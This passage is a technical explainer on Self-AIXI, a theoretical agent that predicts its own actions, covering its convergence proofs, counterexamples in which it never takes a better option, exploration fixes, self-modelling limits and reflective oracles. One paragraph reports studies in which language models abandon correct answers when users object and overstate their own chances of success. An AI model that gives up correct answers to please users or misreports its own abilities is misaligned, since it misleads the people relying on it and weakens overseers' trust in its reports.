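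As the robot keeps loading, the predicted chance that it will load rises towards 0.9 but never exceeds it, because neither candidate matches the robot, which always loads. Catt and colleagues' proof that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI assumes that the agent's actual policy is among the candidates. The proof also relies on other conditions that later work disputes.

### Related learning methods

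Policy iteration, a standard method for problems with known rules, alternates the same two operations. It calculates the current policy's value in every situation, then changes the policy to take the best action according to those values. For the delivery robot, the first round would choose loading at the bay, and the second would choose walking there from the far end. Self-AIXI arrives at the same choices more slowly because it improves only in the situation it is in and has to learn each improvement from its own record before building on it. Kim and Lee interpret AIQI, their value-predicting agent, similarly. At every step it evaluates the whole history as if a single policy had produced it, then improves on that policy with its next action.

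Catt and colleagues also compare Self-AIXI with temporal-difference learning, or TD(0), which corrects a stored value after every step. Suppose an agent values its current situation at 2, receives a reward of 1, and arrives in a situation it values at 3. With γ = 0.9, the one-step return is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, so the agent moves its estimate part of the way from 2 to 3.7. Self-AIXI resembles TD(0) agents because it also picks the action with the highest current estimate. But it stores weights instead of values and recalculates the values from them, so one surprising action can change its estimates for many situations at once, as happened when the robot loaded a single parcel.

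The closest practical relatives are AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, and its successor MuZero, which learns its own model of the game. Both search a tree of possible moves, then train a neural network to predict the moves that the search favoured. The network guides the next search, which produces better moves to learn from. Catt and colleagues argue that a pure planner wastes effort by planning again after every new observation, whereas a network keeps the results of earlier searches. They wanted a theoretical account of this practice, which engineers had adopted because it worked. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) calls Self-AIXI an extreme case of the approach, with the search removed. It adds that people arguably plan like this too, since we make plans without knowing which strategy we will end up following.

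Even without the search, an exact average has to cover every possible future. But an average is much easier to estimate than a series of nested maxima. The agent can simulate 500 futures, drawing each action from the self-model and each observation from the environment model, and average their totals. The standard error is then at most about 2.2% of the range of possible totals, however many steps each future contains. A planner can't use this method directly, because it has to find the best action at every later step.

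### What each kind of prediction gains and costs

An agent that predicts its own actions gets a complete example at every step, because it knows at once what it did, while an agent that predicts values has to wait for the results. With a window of 44 steps, AIQI needs 44 predictors, and each receives only about 22 returns in 1,000 steps. But AIQI needs no environment model, whereas Self-AIXI needs one that can forecast rewards far ahead, and this may be harder to learn. For example, a robot with a camera might find it easy to predict that a trip will go well but very hard to predict what it will see on the way.

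Keeping the self-model separate from the environment model helps when some of the data comes from another agent. In Kim and Lee's example, AIQI chose an opening worth 0.3 over one that could have earned 1, because the earlier policy had rarely finished the sequence that earned 1. Self-AIXI would make the same mistake if its self-model had learned from those actions. But the environment responds the same way whoever is acting, so Self-AIXI's designers could use the old data for the environment model alone, which they couldn't do with a record of past values. The agent would then choose the better opening if its self-model predicted more than a 30% chance of finishing the sequence.

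A damaged agent can learn faster by predicting its actions than by predicting its values. The robot is choosing between the cool corridor, worth 10 points, and the hot room, which adds 3 points but may damage its processor. Suppose one candidate policy still picks the better action 90% of the time after overheating, while the other picks at random. The hot room is worth 12 points under the first policy and 8 under the second, so with equal weights it is worth 10, the same as the corridor. If the robot tries the hot room and its first action afterwards is bad, the weights become 1/6 and 5/6 and the value of the hot room drops to 8.67. A robot that learned from ten-step totals could not learn anything until it had finished the job.

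This example goes beyond Self-AIXI's definition, which assumes the agent takes the highest-valued action at every step and so never has a damaged processor. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that Self-AIXI has a self-model but does not model itself as part of its environment. Self-AIXI can represent damage only through candidate policies that behave differently after certain histories.

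Predicting values works better than predicting actions when an agent can be upgraded. Hibbard's agent can forecast the gain from an upgrade without predicting the decisions that produce it. A practical version of Self-AIXI would have to predict decisions that it can't yet compute, so its self-model would probably underestimate the upgraded agent. The theoretical Self-AIXI avoids this problem only because it has unlimited computation.

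Catt and colleagues see the separate self-model as a safety advantage because people can study it on its own. Designers could look up the probability the agent assigns to switching off a camera in a given situation. A value predictor would return only a number such as 6.2, which mixes the agent's expected behaviour with its beliefs about the world. The advantage shrinks if the self-model is a large neural network, and Catt and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees no longer hold for such a black-box predictor. A more basic limit is that the self-model contains what the agent expects to do, which may differ from what it will do. For example, the delivery robot was certain to load on its first shift at the bay, but its self-model had given loading a 20% chance beforehand.

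### Tests in five small environments

Catt and colleagues tested the idea by modifying MC-AIXI-CTW, the approximation of AIXI from *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009). This program models its environment with context-tree weighting, an efficient way of averaging over many predictors that each use a different stretch of recent data. It estimates action values by Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulated future includes a rollout, a quick continuation in which the original program picks actions at random. The modified program, MC-Self-AIXI, instead picks them with a second context-tree model that has learned to predict the agent's own actions.

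Both programs therefore still search a tree, and the self-model replaces only the random rollouts. So the experiment is a better test of the AlphaZero approach than of Self-AIXI's one-step rule.

Each program ran once in each environment for 10,000 steps, with 500 simulations per decision. The chance of a random exploratory action started at 20% and fell below 1% by step 3,000. The scores are average rewards per step over the last 2,000 steps:

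| Environment | Steps searched ahead | MC-AIXI | MC-Self-AIXI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | 8 | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | 5 | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 grid | 12 | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 4 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Kuhn poker | 2 | 1.98 | 1.93 |

The self-model helped a lot in the first three environments. In the cheese maze, every move into a free cell gives a reward of −1 and finding the cheese gives 10, so an average of −1.0 suggests that the original program almost never found it. In the grid, the only reward is in one corner, and the agent can't see where it is. An agent that could see would average about 0.31, so 0.24 is a good score. The original program's score of 0.0 is surprisingly poor, since even random moves would sometimes reach the corner.

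In Tiger, the agent can open one of two doors or listen. Opening the door with gold behind it gives a reward of 10, and opening the one with a tiger gives −100. Listening gives −1 and a report of where the tiger is, which is right 85% of the time. An agent that opened a door as soon as the reports favoured one side by two would average a reward of about 1.08 per step. MC-Self-AIXI reached less than half of that, although Catt and colleagues describe it as approaching optimal performance.

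They found no significant difference in the other two games. The best possible average in this version of rock-paper-scissors is 0.25, so both programs were already close. The poker scores look too high because the best possible average against this opponent is 1/18 per round. The original program adds a constant to make all rewards non-negative, and the reported poker scores seem to include it. If that constant was 2, the most a player can lose in a round, the actual averages were −0.02 and −0.07.

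With only one run per environment, we can't tell how much of any gap is due to luck. Catt and colleagues also point out that MC-AIXI can play all these games optimally with more data and computation. The results suggest that a self-model helps an agent get more from a small amount of search. They don't show that an agent can do without search, or compare predicting actions with predicting values.

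### Agents that simulate their own programs

An agent doesn't need to learn a self-model if it can read its own program. *Reflexive anticipatory reasoning by BDI agents* (Hübner, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to belief-desire-intention agents, which choose among plans that a developer has written. For every situation, the program lists the possible actions in order of preference. The agent simulates its future by taking the first action listed for each situation it reaches. The simulation follows one path instead of a tree, so the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

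The agent checks this path for problems, such as a missed deadline or a loop back to a place it has already visited. If it finds one, it searches the other actions on its lists until it reaches a situation from which its normal behaviour leads to the goal.

Hübner and colleagues tested this on a grid where walls block the direct route. In the simplest layout, an agent without foresight got stuck in a loop, and an agent that could foresee trouble but not search for alternatives gave up before taking a step. An agent that could also search for alternatives always reached its destination. It took 15 actions and examined 8,414 simulated states when it left its usual path as early as possible, compared with 19 actions and 2,578 states when it left as late as possible. In a harder layout, removing three useless directions from the agent's lists cut the search by about 35%.

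Foresight was less useful when walls appeared and disappeared at random. The agent multiplied the probabilities of its predicted steps and stopped looking ahead when the product fell below a set level. If each step is 98% certain and the level is 90%, for example, it can predict five steps ahead. With the level at 90% and a wall changing about once every ten steps, the agent crossed the grid in only 30% of trials, mostly because it spent too long searching. It did better when walls changed more often, because it then gave up on prediction and waited or moved at random. These failures came from the environment model and the time spent searching. The agent had perfect knowledge of its own program, which a learning agent may not have.

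### Language models' forecasts of their own behaviour

Language models have so far shown little knowledge of their own tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how often 12 models did things such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected, and asked each model to predict its own rates. Across nine evaluations, predictions from a general description had a correlation of only 0.04 with actual behaviour, where 1 would be perfect. Showing the models the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but asking them to predict the behaviour of "capable AI agents in general" instead gave 0.28. Further training raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy at predicting features of its answers to single prompts from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation for its general tendencies rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Training models on records of their own behaviour also changed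 that behaviour, much as Self-AIXI's choices change while its self-model learns. More favourably, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers helped predict their behaviour more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones. However, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites researchers who attribute such advantages to every model resembling itself more than it resembles any other.

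Forecasts of success are closer to what Hibbard's agent needs, and they have similar weaknesses. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models for their chance of success before short Python tasks and after each step of longer software tasks. The models tended to be overconfident, and many did not improve with experience, though Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 did. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that agents' estimates were less accurate after they had seen a proposed solution than before the attempt. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) recorded the confidence of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, at each step of household tasks in a text-based simulation. When a successful and a failed attempt at the same task were compared, confidence was higher in the successful one about 65% of the time (chance is 50%). Counting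 the steps taken so far did better, at 75% in one set of runs and 68% in another.

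## Checking whether one-step choices reach the best policy

Self-AIXI improves on its predicted behaviour one action at a time and then learns from what it did. Catt and colleagues proved that it eventually performs as well as AIXI if a certain condition holds. They conjectured that the condition holds, but later work showed that it can fail, because an agent can pass up a good opportunity forever if it wrongly expects to waste it. Occasionally acting at random fixes this, though the random actions can be worse than the ones the agent would have chosen.

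### What the 2023 theorem states

At each history h, the theorem compares V*(h), the value of planning fully from h onwards as AIXI does, with the value of continuing to choose one step at a time as Self-AIXI does. Both values are calculated with the agent's environment mixture. According to the theorem, the expected gap between them shrinks to zero as the history grows, whichever environment in the mixture is the real one.

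This makes the two agents equally good by the mixture's estimate, which may be wrong. Catt and colleagues have another theorem about performance in the real environment, but it also requires the mixture to predict correctly what would happen if AIXI took over from Self-AIXI. Self-AIXI's history may hold little evidence about that, because AIXI might do things that Self-AIXI has never tried.

### How the proof works

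The proof begins by showing that the self-model's predictions become accurate. Suppose the agent's actual policy is deterministic and is one of the self-model's candidates, with a starting weight of 1/1024. Whenever the self-model gives a probability of one half or less to the action the agent takes, Bayes' rule at least doubles the weight of the actual policy. That weight never falls and can't exceed 1, so this can happen at most ten times, however long the agent runs. Catt and colleagues use a stronger result, in which the self-model's predictions about the agent's whole future converge to the truth.

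The next step concerns the one-step gain. This is the difference between the best action value and the value the self-model predicts:

gain(h) = maxₐ Q(ha) − V(h)

If the self-model already expects the agent to take the best action, there is nothing to gain. The delivery robot's gain at the loading bay was 4 − 0.8 = 3.2 before it first loaded a parcel, and 4 − 2.2 = 1.8 afterwards. It would have shrunk to zero if one of the candidate policies had always loaded. (Catt and colleagues treat the best action value as equal to the value of Self-AIXI's actual policy. The actual policy can do better, because it also improves on its predictions at later steps, but the argument still works.)

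It remains to show that a policy with almost no one-step gain is close to the best policy. Let the shortfall G(h) be V*(h) − V(h), the amount by which the predicted value falls below the value of full planning. With ξ for the environment mixture and o for an observation with its reward, the definitions give:

G(h) ≤ gain(h) + γ · maxₐ Σₒ ξ(o | ha) · G(hao)

So the current shortfall is at most the current gain plus the discounted shortfall at the next step, after the action that makes the next shortfall largest. If the agent always took that action, we could apply the inequality repeatedly along its own history. The gains along this history are tiny and discounting makes their sum finite, so the shortfall would be tiny too.

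But the agent may never take that action. Catt and colleagues therefore assume that the shortfall is not much larger after other actions. On average, the shortfall after the worst action must be at most 1 + α times the shortfall after the agent's usual behaviour, where 1 + α is less than 1/γ. They call a policy that meets this condition "sensible off-policy".

The shortfall after the worst action can be up to about 11% larger with γ = 0.9, but only about 1% larger with γ = 0.99. If γ = 0.9, α = 0.05 and the gain stays below β, the shortfall is at most β × (1 + 0.945 + 0.945² + …), or about 18β, so it goes to zero as β does.

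Catt and colleagues conjectured that Self-AIXI meets the condition except in some exotic classes of environments. The proof of their main theorem depends on the condition, although the theorem does not restate it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* calls the condition "slightly unnatural" and notes that nobody has shown it to hold for any combination of policies and environments.

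### An investment the agent never starts

The condition can fail. Suppose an agent has an offer that stays open until the agent accepts it. The first investment costs 1. If the agent invests again immediately, it receives 10 and the offer ends. If it rests instead, it loses its stake. Resting at any other time pays 0. Without discounting, a full planner sees a net gain of 9 and invests.

Let p be the probability that the self-model gives to a second investment. One-step lookahead values the first investment at −1 + 10p, so the agent invests only if p exceeds 0.1. If p = 0.05, the estimated value of investing is −0.5 and the agent rests. Resting changes nothing, so the agent rests at every later step too.

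The agent's 5% estimate of its chance of investing again is wrong. If it had invested once, it would compare 10 for investing again with 0 for resting, and would certainly invest. But it never reaches that history, so it never observes the choice. The estimate is an off-path belief, a prediction about histories that the agent's own behaviour never produces.

Learning does not help here, even if the self-model includes the correct policy. Suppose it has two candidates:

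- One always rests. It has a weight of 0.95.
- The other rests at the start but completes any investment that has begun. It has a weight of 0.05.

The second candidate describes this agent exactly. Both candidates predict every rest with certainty, so no amount of resting changes their weights. On the path the agent follows, its self-model predicts its actions perfectly and its one-step gain is zero.

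The weights in this example could arise from an ordinary preference for short programs. A learner with that preference might well give more weight to "always rest" than to a rule with an exception. If these were the only two candidates and the correct rule were just 4 bits longer, the correct rule would get a weight of 1/17, or about 0.06, and the agent would still rest.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the example fails the condition from the proof. Full planning is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 at the start, while the self-model predicts 0, so the shortfall is 8. It is still 8 after another rest. After a first investment, the best value is 10 and the predicted value is 0.5, so the shortfall is 9.5. That is an increase of 19%, and the condition allows only 11%. The condition holds in this example exactly when 9p is greater than 1, which is when one-step lookahead would invest anyway, so assuming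 the condition comes close to assuming that there is no trap.

The delivery robot corrected a similar mistake only because one of its shifts happened to start at the loading bay, whereas the investor is never in a position where it has already invested once.

Looking two steps ahead solves the original problem, because the agent then chooses both investments itself and sees the net gain of 9. But suppose the offer requires two payments of 1 before a third investment pays 10. An agent with two-step lookahead chooses the first two actions and leaves the third to its self-model, so it values investing at −2 + 0.5 = −1.5 and rests. With three-step lookahead it would invest, but it would rest if the offer required three payments first. For any fixed number of steps, an offer that takes one more step can make the agent rest when investing is better.

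### The general counterexample

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that universal agents can fall into this kind of trap. For any fixed number k of planning steps, there is a computable environment and a universal machine for which the k-step agent never converges to the full planner. Self-AIXI is the case k = 1. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, had indicated that Self-AIXI could fail in this way but had not proved it rigorously.

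In the environment, the agent can play "up" or "down" at each step. It receives a reward of R for playing up if it has never played down, and a reward of 1 whenever its last k + 1 actions, including the current one, were all down. Otherwise it receives no reward. The proof sets R between γ^(k+1) and γ^k.

Take k = 1 and γ = 0.9, so that R must be between 0.81 and 0.9, and let R = 0.85. The agent has played up so far and is considering these futures:

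| Future | Total discounted reward |
|---|---|
| Up forever | 8.5 |
| Down forever | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Down, then up, then as much reward as possible | at most 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 |

Playing down forever is best. But if the self-model assigns probability close to 1 to the agent going back to up after one down, the agent values playing down at about 8.1 at most. It therefore plays up forever and earns 0.85 per step, while AIXI plays down from the start and earns 1 per step from its second step onwards.

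The range for R keeps the proof simple, but the trap can be much worse. As the paper shows in a simpler case, if the self-model predicts with certainty that the agent will play up forever afterwards, the agent values down at 0. Any positive R then keeps it playing up. With R = 0.1, it would get a total of 1 when 9 was available.

The harder part of the proof is giving a universal agent such a pessimistic self-model. The agent's hypotheses include every program, so some will predict that it keeps playing down. But a program's weight depends on its code length, which depends on the universal machine that reads the code. The proof therefore uses a machine designed with two special features.

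First, the machine assigns its shortest codes to several differently written copies of one program, which always plays up when used as a policy and is the up-or-down game when used as an environment. With ten copies, the weights are at least 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, adding up to more than 99.9%. The agent therefore starts out almost certain of the correct environment and of playing up.

The ten copies alone would not be enough, because a single down contradicts all of them and the self-model's prediction would then depend on the remaining programs. So the machine also gives every other program a modified twin, which behaves like the original until it sees k downs in a row and then always plays up. With ten copies at the front of the list, each twin's code is at least 9 bits shorter than the original's, which gives it at least 512 times the weight. After k downs, the twins outweigh the originals,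 so the self-model still predicts up.

The failure comes from contrived weights on the standard set of hypotheses, and it can occur even when the agent's actual policy is among them throughout. The exception Catt and colleagues had allowed for was a strange set of hypotheses, so it does not cover this case. The theorem shows that nobody can prove convergence for all universal machines. It does not show that Self-AIXI fails with every one, or with those a designer would be likely to choose. The investment example suggests that traps can also arise without such an elaborate design.

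### Replacing the assumption with exploration

Kim and Lee avoid the assumption by making the agent explore. Their agent, AIQI, predicts its own returns without an environment model and takes a random action on a small fraction τ of its steps. They prove that AIQI is strong asymptotically ε-optimal, meaning that, with probability one, its value eventually stays within ε of the best value available in the real environment from the same history, where values run from 0 to 1. They cite an earlier result that no deterministic agent, including AIXI, can achieve this for ε below 1/4.

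Their proof requires AIQI's hypotheses to include the true distribution of its own returns. It also relies on every action always having some chance of being chosen. With two actions and τ = 0.1, each action has a probability of at least 0.05 at every step, so any plan for the next five actions has a probability of at least 0.05⁵, or 1 in 3.2 million. Bayesian learning drives AIQI's average error to zero, which couldn't happen if its predictions stayed badly wrong after such a sequence. The predictions must therefore eventually become accurate even after unlikely sequences.

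Kim and Lee then follow the best alternative plan for L steps and add up the one-step gains along the way. Later steps can add at most γ^L to the shortfall. As in the earlier proof, a small sum of gains means a small shortfall. But exploration now guarantees that the gains are small along the alternative plan too, so Kim and Lee don't have to assume anything about actions the agent never takes.

The guarantee can take an extremely long time to apply. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the designer wants the agent to come within 0.1 of the best value. The theorem then requires a τ of at most 0.001, a return window of 66 steps and 104 predictors used in turn, and the proof uses alternative plans that last 39 steps. With two actions, the guaranteed chance of following one particular plan at random is 0.0005³⁹, which is less than 1 in 10¹²⁸. AIQI may learn much faster in practice, because many environments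 don't require it to test such long plans separately, but the proof does not show this.

Kim and Lee apply the same method to Self-AIXI and describe the result as asymptotic ε-optimality "without any ad-hoc assumptions". This seems to contradict the counterexample, but they first add random exploration to Self-AIXI. The two results are about different agents:

| | Counterexample | Kim and Lee's result |
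|---|---|---|
| Agent | Self-AIXI, or any planner with a fixed number of steps, without exploration | Self-AIXI with random exploration |
| Hypotheses | All programs, with weights from a specially designed machine | Any set that includes the real environment and the exploring agent's own policy |
| Standard of comparison | The best plan according to the agent's own mixture | The best policy in the real environment |
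| Conclusion | The gap can remain forever | The gap eventually stays within ε |

Exploration does correct the agent's behaviour in the up-or-down game. When k = 1, a single random down ends the reward for playing up, but the next down then earns a reward of 1 immediately. One-step lookahead takes this reward into account, so the agent plays down again, and its self-model begins to learn from the new behaviour. The contrived weights may slow this learning but can't prevent it, because Kim and Lee's theorem holds for any positive weights. In both results, the agent can be among its own hypotheses if programs have access to a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it.

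The standards of optimality also differ. Under the 2023 theorem, the gap to AIXI would shrink to zero, whereas an exploring agent keeps making random mistakes and only gets within ε. Kim and Lee instead compare their agent with the best policy in the real environment, a standard AIXI itself can fail to meet. But they always measure from the agent's present history, so past mistakes don't count. An agent that has destroyed itself meets the standard perfectly, because no policy could get any reward from that point.

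### Checks and repairs for a designer

Designers can't easily check the condition from the 2023 proof, because computing V*(h) requires the full planning that the agent was meant to avoid. It takes less computation to calculate what the agent's rule would choose at histories it hasn't reached and compare this with the self-model's forecast. In the two-step investment, this would show that the self-model assigns continuing a probability of 0.05, although the agent would certainly continue.

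But the check has to cover enough steps. In the three-step investment, an agent that had invested once would value investing again at −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so it would in fact rest. The forecast and the rule nearly agree at that point, and the error shows up only after two investments. Each extra step multiplies the number of histories to check. Designers could instead start some training runs partway through a promising sequence, as happened by chance to the delivery robot, but they would have to guess which sequences matter.

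**Random exploration** is supported by the strongest theorem. If the investor takes a random action on 2% of its steps, and so invests by accident on 1% of them, it would start the two-step investment after about 100 steps on average. It would then almost always complete it. If the two candidate policies include the same 2% randomness, a single completed investment raises the weight of the correct policy from 5% to 84%, and the agent would deliberately accept the next such offer.

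Longer sequences are much harder to find. An offer that needs five investments in a row requires four accidents in succession, and the chance of that starting at any given step is 1 in 100 million. Exploration can also be fatal. If one of ten actions always destroys the agent and τ = 0.001, the agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying itself at each step and a less than 1% chance of surviving 50,000 steps. Catt and colleagues chose a weaker standard partly because of this risk, citing a result that agents which meet the stronger standards of asymptotic optimality "die with certainty".

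*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* suggests Thompson sampling as a more directed form of exploration. The agent picks one hypothesis at random, according to the weights, and acts on it for a while. It can then carry out a whole sequence of actions without relying on chance to produce each one. If the method also worked for self-models, the investor would act on the correct candidate about 5% of the time. The paper leaves it to future work to adapt the method to agents that model themselves.

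**Longer planning** also works if the planning horizon grows without limit and the agent's calculation errors shrink to zero. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that such an agent eventually chooses almost as well as its own beliefs allow, without the off-policy condition or random actions. But the computation needed grows exponentially with the horizon. The agent also assumes that it will choose well at every step it plans, so it again makes the full planner's mistakes about locks and damage within that horizon.

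Longer planning also does not correct an agent's wrong beliefs about parts of the environment its policy never reaches. A planner that wrongly believes the second investment pays only 0.5 will keep resting, just like an agent that doubts its own follow-through. The paper shows that, with suitable beliefs, any deterministic policy can look best to the agent, which then never sees evidence to the contrary. The value of information gives full planners some protection, since their plans include making better choices after learning something new. Self-AIXI gets less protection, because a discovery adds to its predicted value only if its self-model predicts that the agent will use what it learned.

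**An optimistic self-model** would give high starting weights to policies that use their opportunities well. If the investor began with p = 0.5, it would value the first investment at 4, invest, and find that it does complete the sequence. No published theorem seems to cover this repair. The closest is another result by Catt and colleagues, that Self-AIXI learns to be optimal in every environment of a class if some policy can. The result assumes that the self-model's predicted value never falls much below that of a series of policies that become optimal. This assumption fails for the investor, and they had not yet found an interesting class where it holds.

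Optimism does little harm if the agent can recover from its mistakes. Suppose a fault stops the investor from completing most investments, and its self-model gives equal weight to a policy that completes 95% of them and one that completes 5%. After one failure, p falls from 0.5 to 0.095, which is just below the threshold, so the agent stops investing after losing 1. But if the first mistake destroys the agent or permanently locks its actuators, it cannot act on the correction. And if the self-model is so optimistic that it always predicts the best action, the agent is a full planner again.

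## Fitting the agent inside its own hypotheses

The convergence proofs for Self-AIXI assume that the agent's own policy is among the candidates in its self-model. This is hard to arrange, and a short argument seems to show it is impossible.

Suppose a robot at a junction has a program that predicts whether it will turn left or right. The robot runs the program, reads the prediction and turns the other way. This makes either prediction wrong, so no program can always predict this robot's turn correctly if the robot sees the prediction before it turns.

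### What the contradiction rules out

The argument works only if the prediction is always right, the robot receives it before choosing, and the robot is free to defy it. Many kinds of self-prediction don't meet all of these conditions.

A robot can hold a full copy of its own program, because a theorem of Stephen Kleene shows that programs can be written to obtain their own text. But the robot can have this text without knowing what the program will output. If it tries to find its next move by running the copy, the copy starts by running another copy, and so on, and the robot never moves.

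An engineer can also predict a choice that is already fixed, by replaying the robot's program on the same camera images. The prediction will be right every time, as long as the robot doesn't see it first. The robot can predict its own turn too, once it has committed to it.

Finally, the robot can predict itself statistically. Suppose it reacts mildly to its forecasts: if it forecasts a left turn with probability q, it turns left with probability 0.9 − 0.5q. If it forecasts 0.9, the true probability becomes 0.45, so the forecast is wrong. A forecast of 0.6 is a fixed point, meaning that it is still correct after the robot has reacted to it, because 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. The contrarian robot has a fixed point only if it tosses a coin when the forecast is exactly one half.

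Self-AIXI is not a contrarian, because it uses its self-model only to forecast later actions. If its current action differs from an earlier forecast, as when the delivery robot first loaded a parcel, it updates the self-model.

### The cost of simulating oneself

Even without a contradiction, an agent may need too much computation for its own hypotheses to simulate it. A commenter on *World-models containing self-models* made this point to Dewey. An agent that runs every hypothesis of up to l bits for up to t steps needs about 2^l × t steps in total, but each hypothesis has only t steps to compute what the whole agent will do.

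With l = 20 and t = 1,000,000, the agent needs about 10¹² steps. On a computer that performs a billion steps per second, each hypothesis runs for a millisecond and the agent runs for about 17 minutes. Doubling t doubles both times, so the agent still takes about a million times as long as any hypothesis on its list. Allowing longer hypotheses increases this ratio. If the agent's own program is 10,000 bits long and the list has to include it, the ratio is about 10³⁰¹⁰, so the agent cuts that program off long before it can produce an action.

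Dewey replied that an agent could use an approximate model of itself. The agent only has to predict an agent as capable as itself, so he thought it would mainly need approximation and some way of handling uncertainty about computations. An approximate model often seems enough in practice. For example, the very short program "load whenever you are at the bay" perfectly predicts the delivery robot, however long the robot takes over each decision.

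The commenter answered that a hypothesis with t steps would still be predicting a computation of 2^l × t steps, and that nobody had a theory of when such predictions work. Dewey agreed that this was the underlying problem. Researchers call this problem logical uncertainty when a computation's program is known but its output is uncertain, and Vingean reflection when the computation is a more capable agent.

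The commenter also objected that Dewey's second model learns what the system tends to do but does not reason about its source code. Suppose a robot's code contains a line that shuts it down when its battery falls below 5%. If the battery has never fallen that low, the robot's record contains no evidence of the rule, but anyone who read the line would know about it.

Hibbard's agent has the same limits because its loop programs cannot contain its own search. *Embedded Agency* describes the corresponding memory problem. An agent smaller than its world cannot store an accurate, detailed model of that world, so the truth is not among its hypotheses, and many guarantees for Bayesian learning do not apply.

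### The grain of truth

Those guarantees depend on a grain of truth, meaning that the agent gives the true hypothesis μ a positive starting weight. If that weight is w in a mixture ξ, then ξ(h) ≥ w · μ(h) for every history h, because the mixture includes μ's share. A forecast that gives probability p to what happens has a loss of log₂(1/p) bits. If w is 2^(−20), the mixture's total loss over the agent's whole life is at most 20 bits more than μ's, but without a grain of truth there is no such limit.

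Self-AIXI needs a grain of truth about its own policy as well as its environment. Designers can't provide this just by working out the agent's policy and adding it to the candidates, because adding it can change the policy.

For example, suppose the delivery robot starts every shift at the far end of the building and counts only the current shift's reward. Sweeping is worth 1, and walking to the bay is worth 4 times the predicted chance that it will load a parcel there. Its only candidate model of its own behaviour is the idler, which loads with probability 0.1 and is equally likely to walk or sweep. Walking therefore seems worth 0.4, so the robot sweeps on every shift, even though it would certainly load if it reached the bay.

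The designers now add this actual policy, "always sweep, but load at the bay", with the same weight as the idler. The predicted chance of loading rises to 0.55 and the value of walking to 2.2, so the robot walks. Walking refutes the new candidate, which assigned probability 1 to sweeping. Only the idler is left, and the robot sweeps from the second shift onwards. Its actual policy is now "walk once, then sweep", which is not a candidate either.

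| Candidates, with equal weights | What the robot does at the far end |
|---|---|
| Idler | Sweeps on every shift |
| Idler, "always sweep" | Walks once, then sweeps |
| Idler, "always sweep", "walk once, then sweep" | Walks twice, then sweeps |
| The same, plus "walk twice, then sweep" | Walks three times, then sweeps |
| Idler, "always walk" | Walks on every shift |

All the candidates except the idler always load at the bay. Adding the robot's latest policy to the list never makes the list include the policy the robot then follows, because the robot always walks once more than its candidates allow. Only "always walk" still describes the robot correctly after being added.

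*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes the same loop for two agents that model each other. When one agent adds the other's policy to its hypotheses, its best policy may change, which makes the other agent's hypotheses out of date. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed this problem for repeated games in 1993. A solution needs a set of policies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

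The set of all computable policies doesn't meet this requirement, because an agent that plans with a mixture over everything computable is not itself computable. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines what can go wrong as a result. The paper's agent predicts its actions and observations as one sequence, using a universal mixture like Solomonoff's. The actions come from outside the mixture's hypotheses, so Wyeth and Hutter make worst-case assumptions about them.

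In Wyeth and Hutter's simplest environment, the reward copies the agent's last action. They adapt a result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane to show that, for some sequences of actions, the probability the mixture assigns to the correct reward keeps dropping well below 1, however long the rule has held. Rescaling the predictions so that they add up to 1 solves the problem for deterministic environments. Wyeth and Hutter also note that their agent might never produce such a sequence, so it may learn well in practice.

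### How a reflective oracle answers a self-defeating question

Benja Fallenstein and colleagues introduced reflective oracles in 2015. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "is the probability that program T outputs 1 greater than p?", where T may use the same oracle. It follows these rules:

- If the probability is greater than p, the answer is yes.
- If the probability is less than p, the answer is no.
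- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let r be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. If r were below one half, the program would output 1 with probability above one half, and the oracle would always have to answer yes, making r = 1. If r were above one half, the oracle would always have to answer no, making r = 0. Both cases are contradictions, so r must be one half. The program then outputs 1 with probability one half, and the third rule allows the oracle to answer at random.

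The same reasoning works for other thresholds. If the program queries the oracle with threshold 0.7, the oracle has to answer yes with probability 0.3, and the program outputs 1 with probability 0.7.

An agent can use the oracle to find the probability of any action by repeated halving. It asks about 0.5, then about 0.25 or 0.75, and after ten questions it has narrowed the probability to an interval about 0.001 wide. It never runs the program it is asking about, so it avoids the endless chain of copies.

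The oracle also resolves ties between actions, which are one reason AIXI is so hard to compute. Suppose action a has value 0.8 and action b has value 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability ½ × (0.8 − 0.6 + 1) = 0.6, and asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than ½. It is, so the agent takes a. If the values were equal, the probability would be exactly ½ and the oracle could give either answer, which is fine because the actions are equally good.

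Some programs never produce an output. The oracle must still treat them as if they did, and it may split the missing probability between 0 and 1 in any way that keeps its answers consistent.

### Putting Self-AIXI in its own policy class

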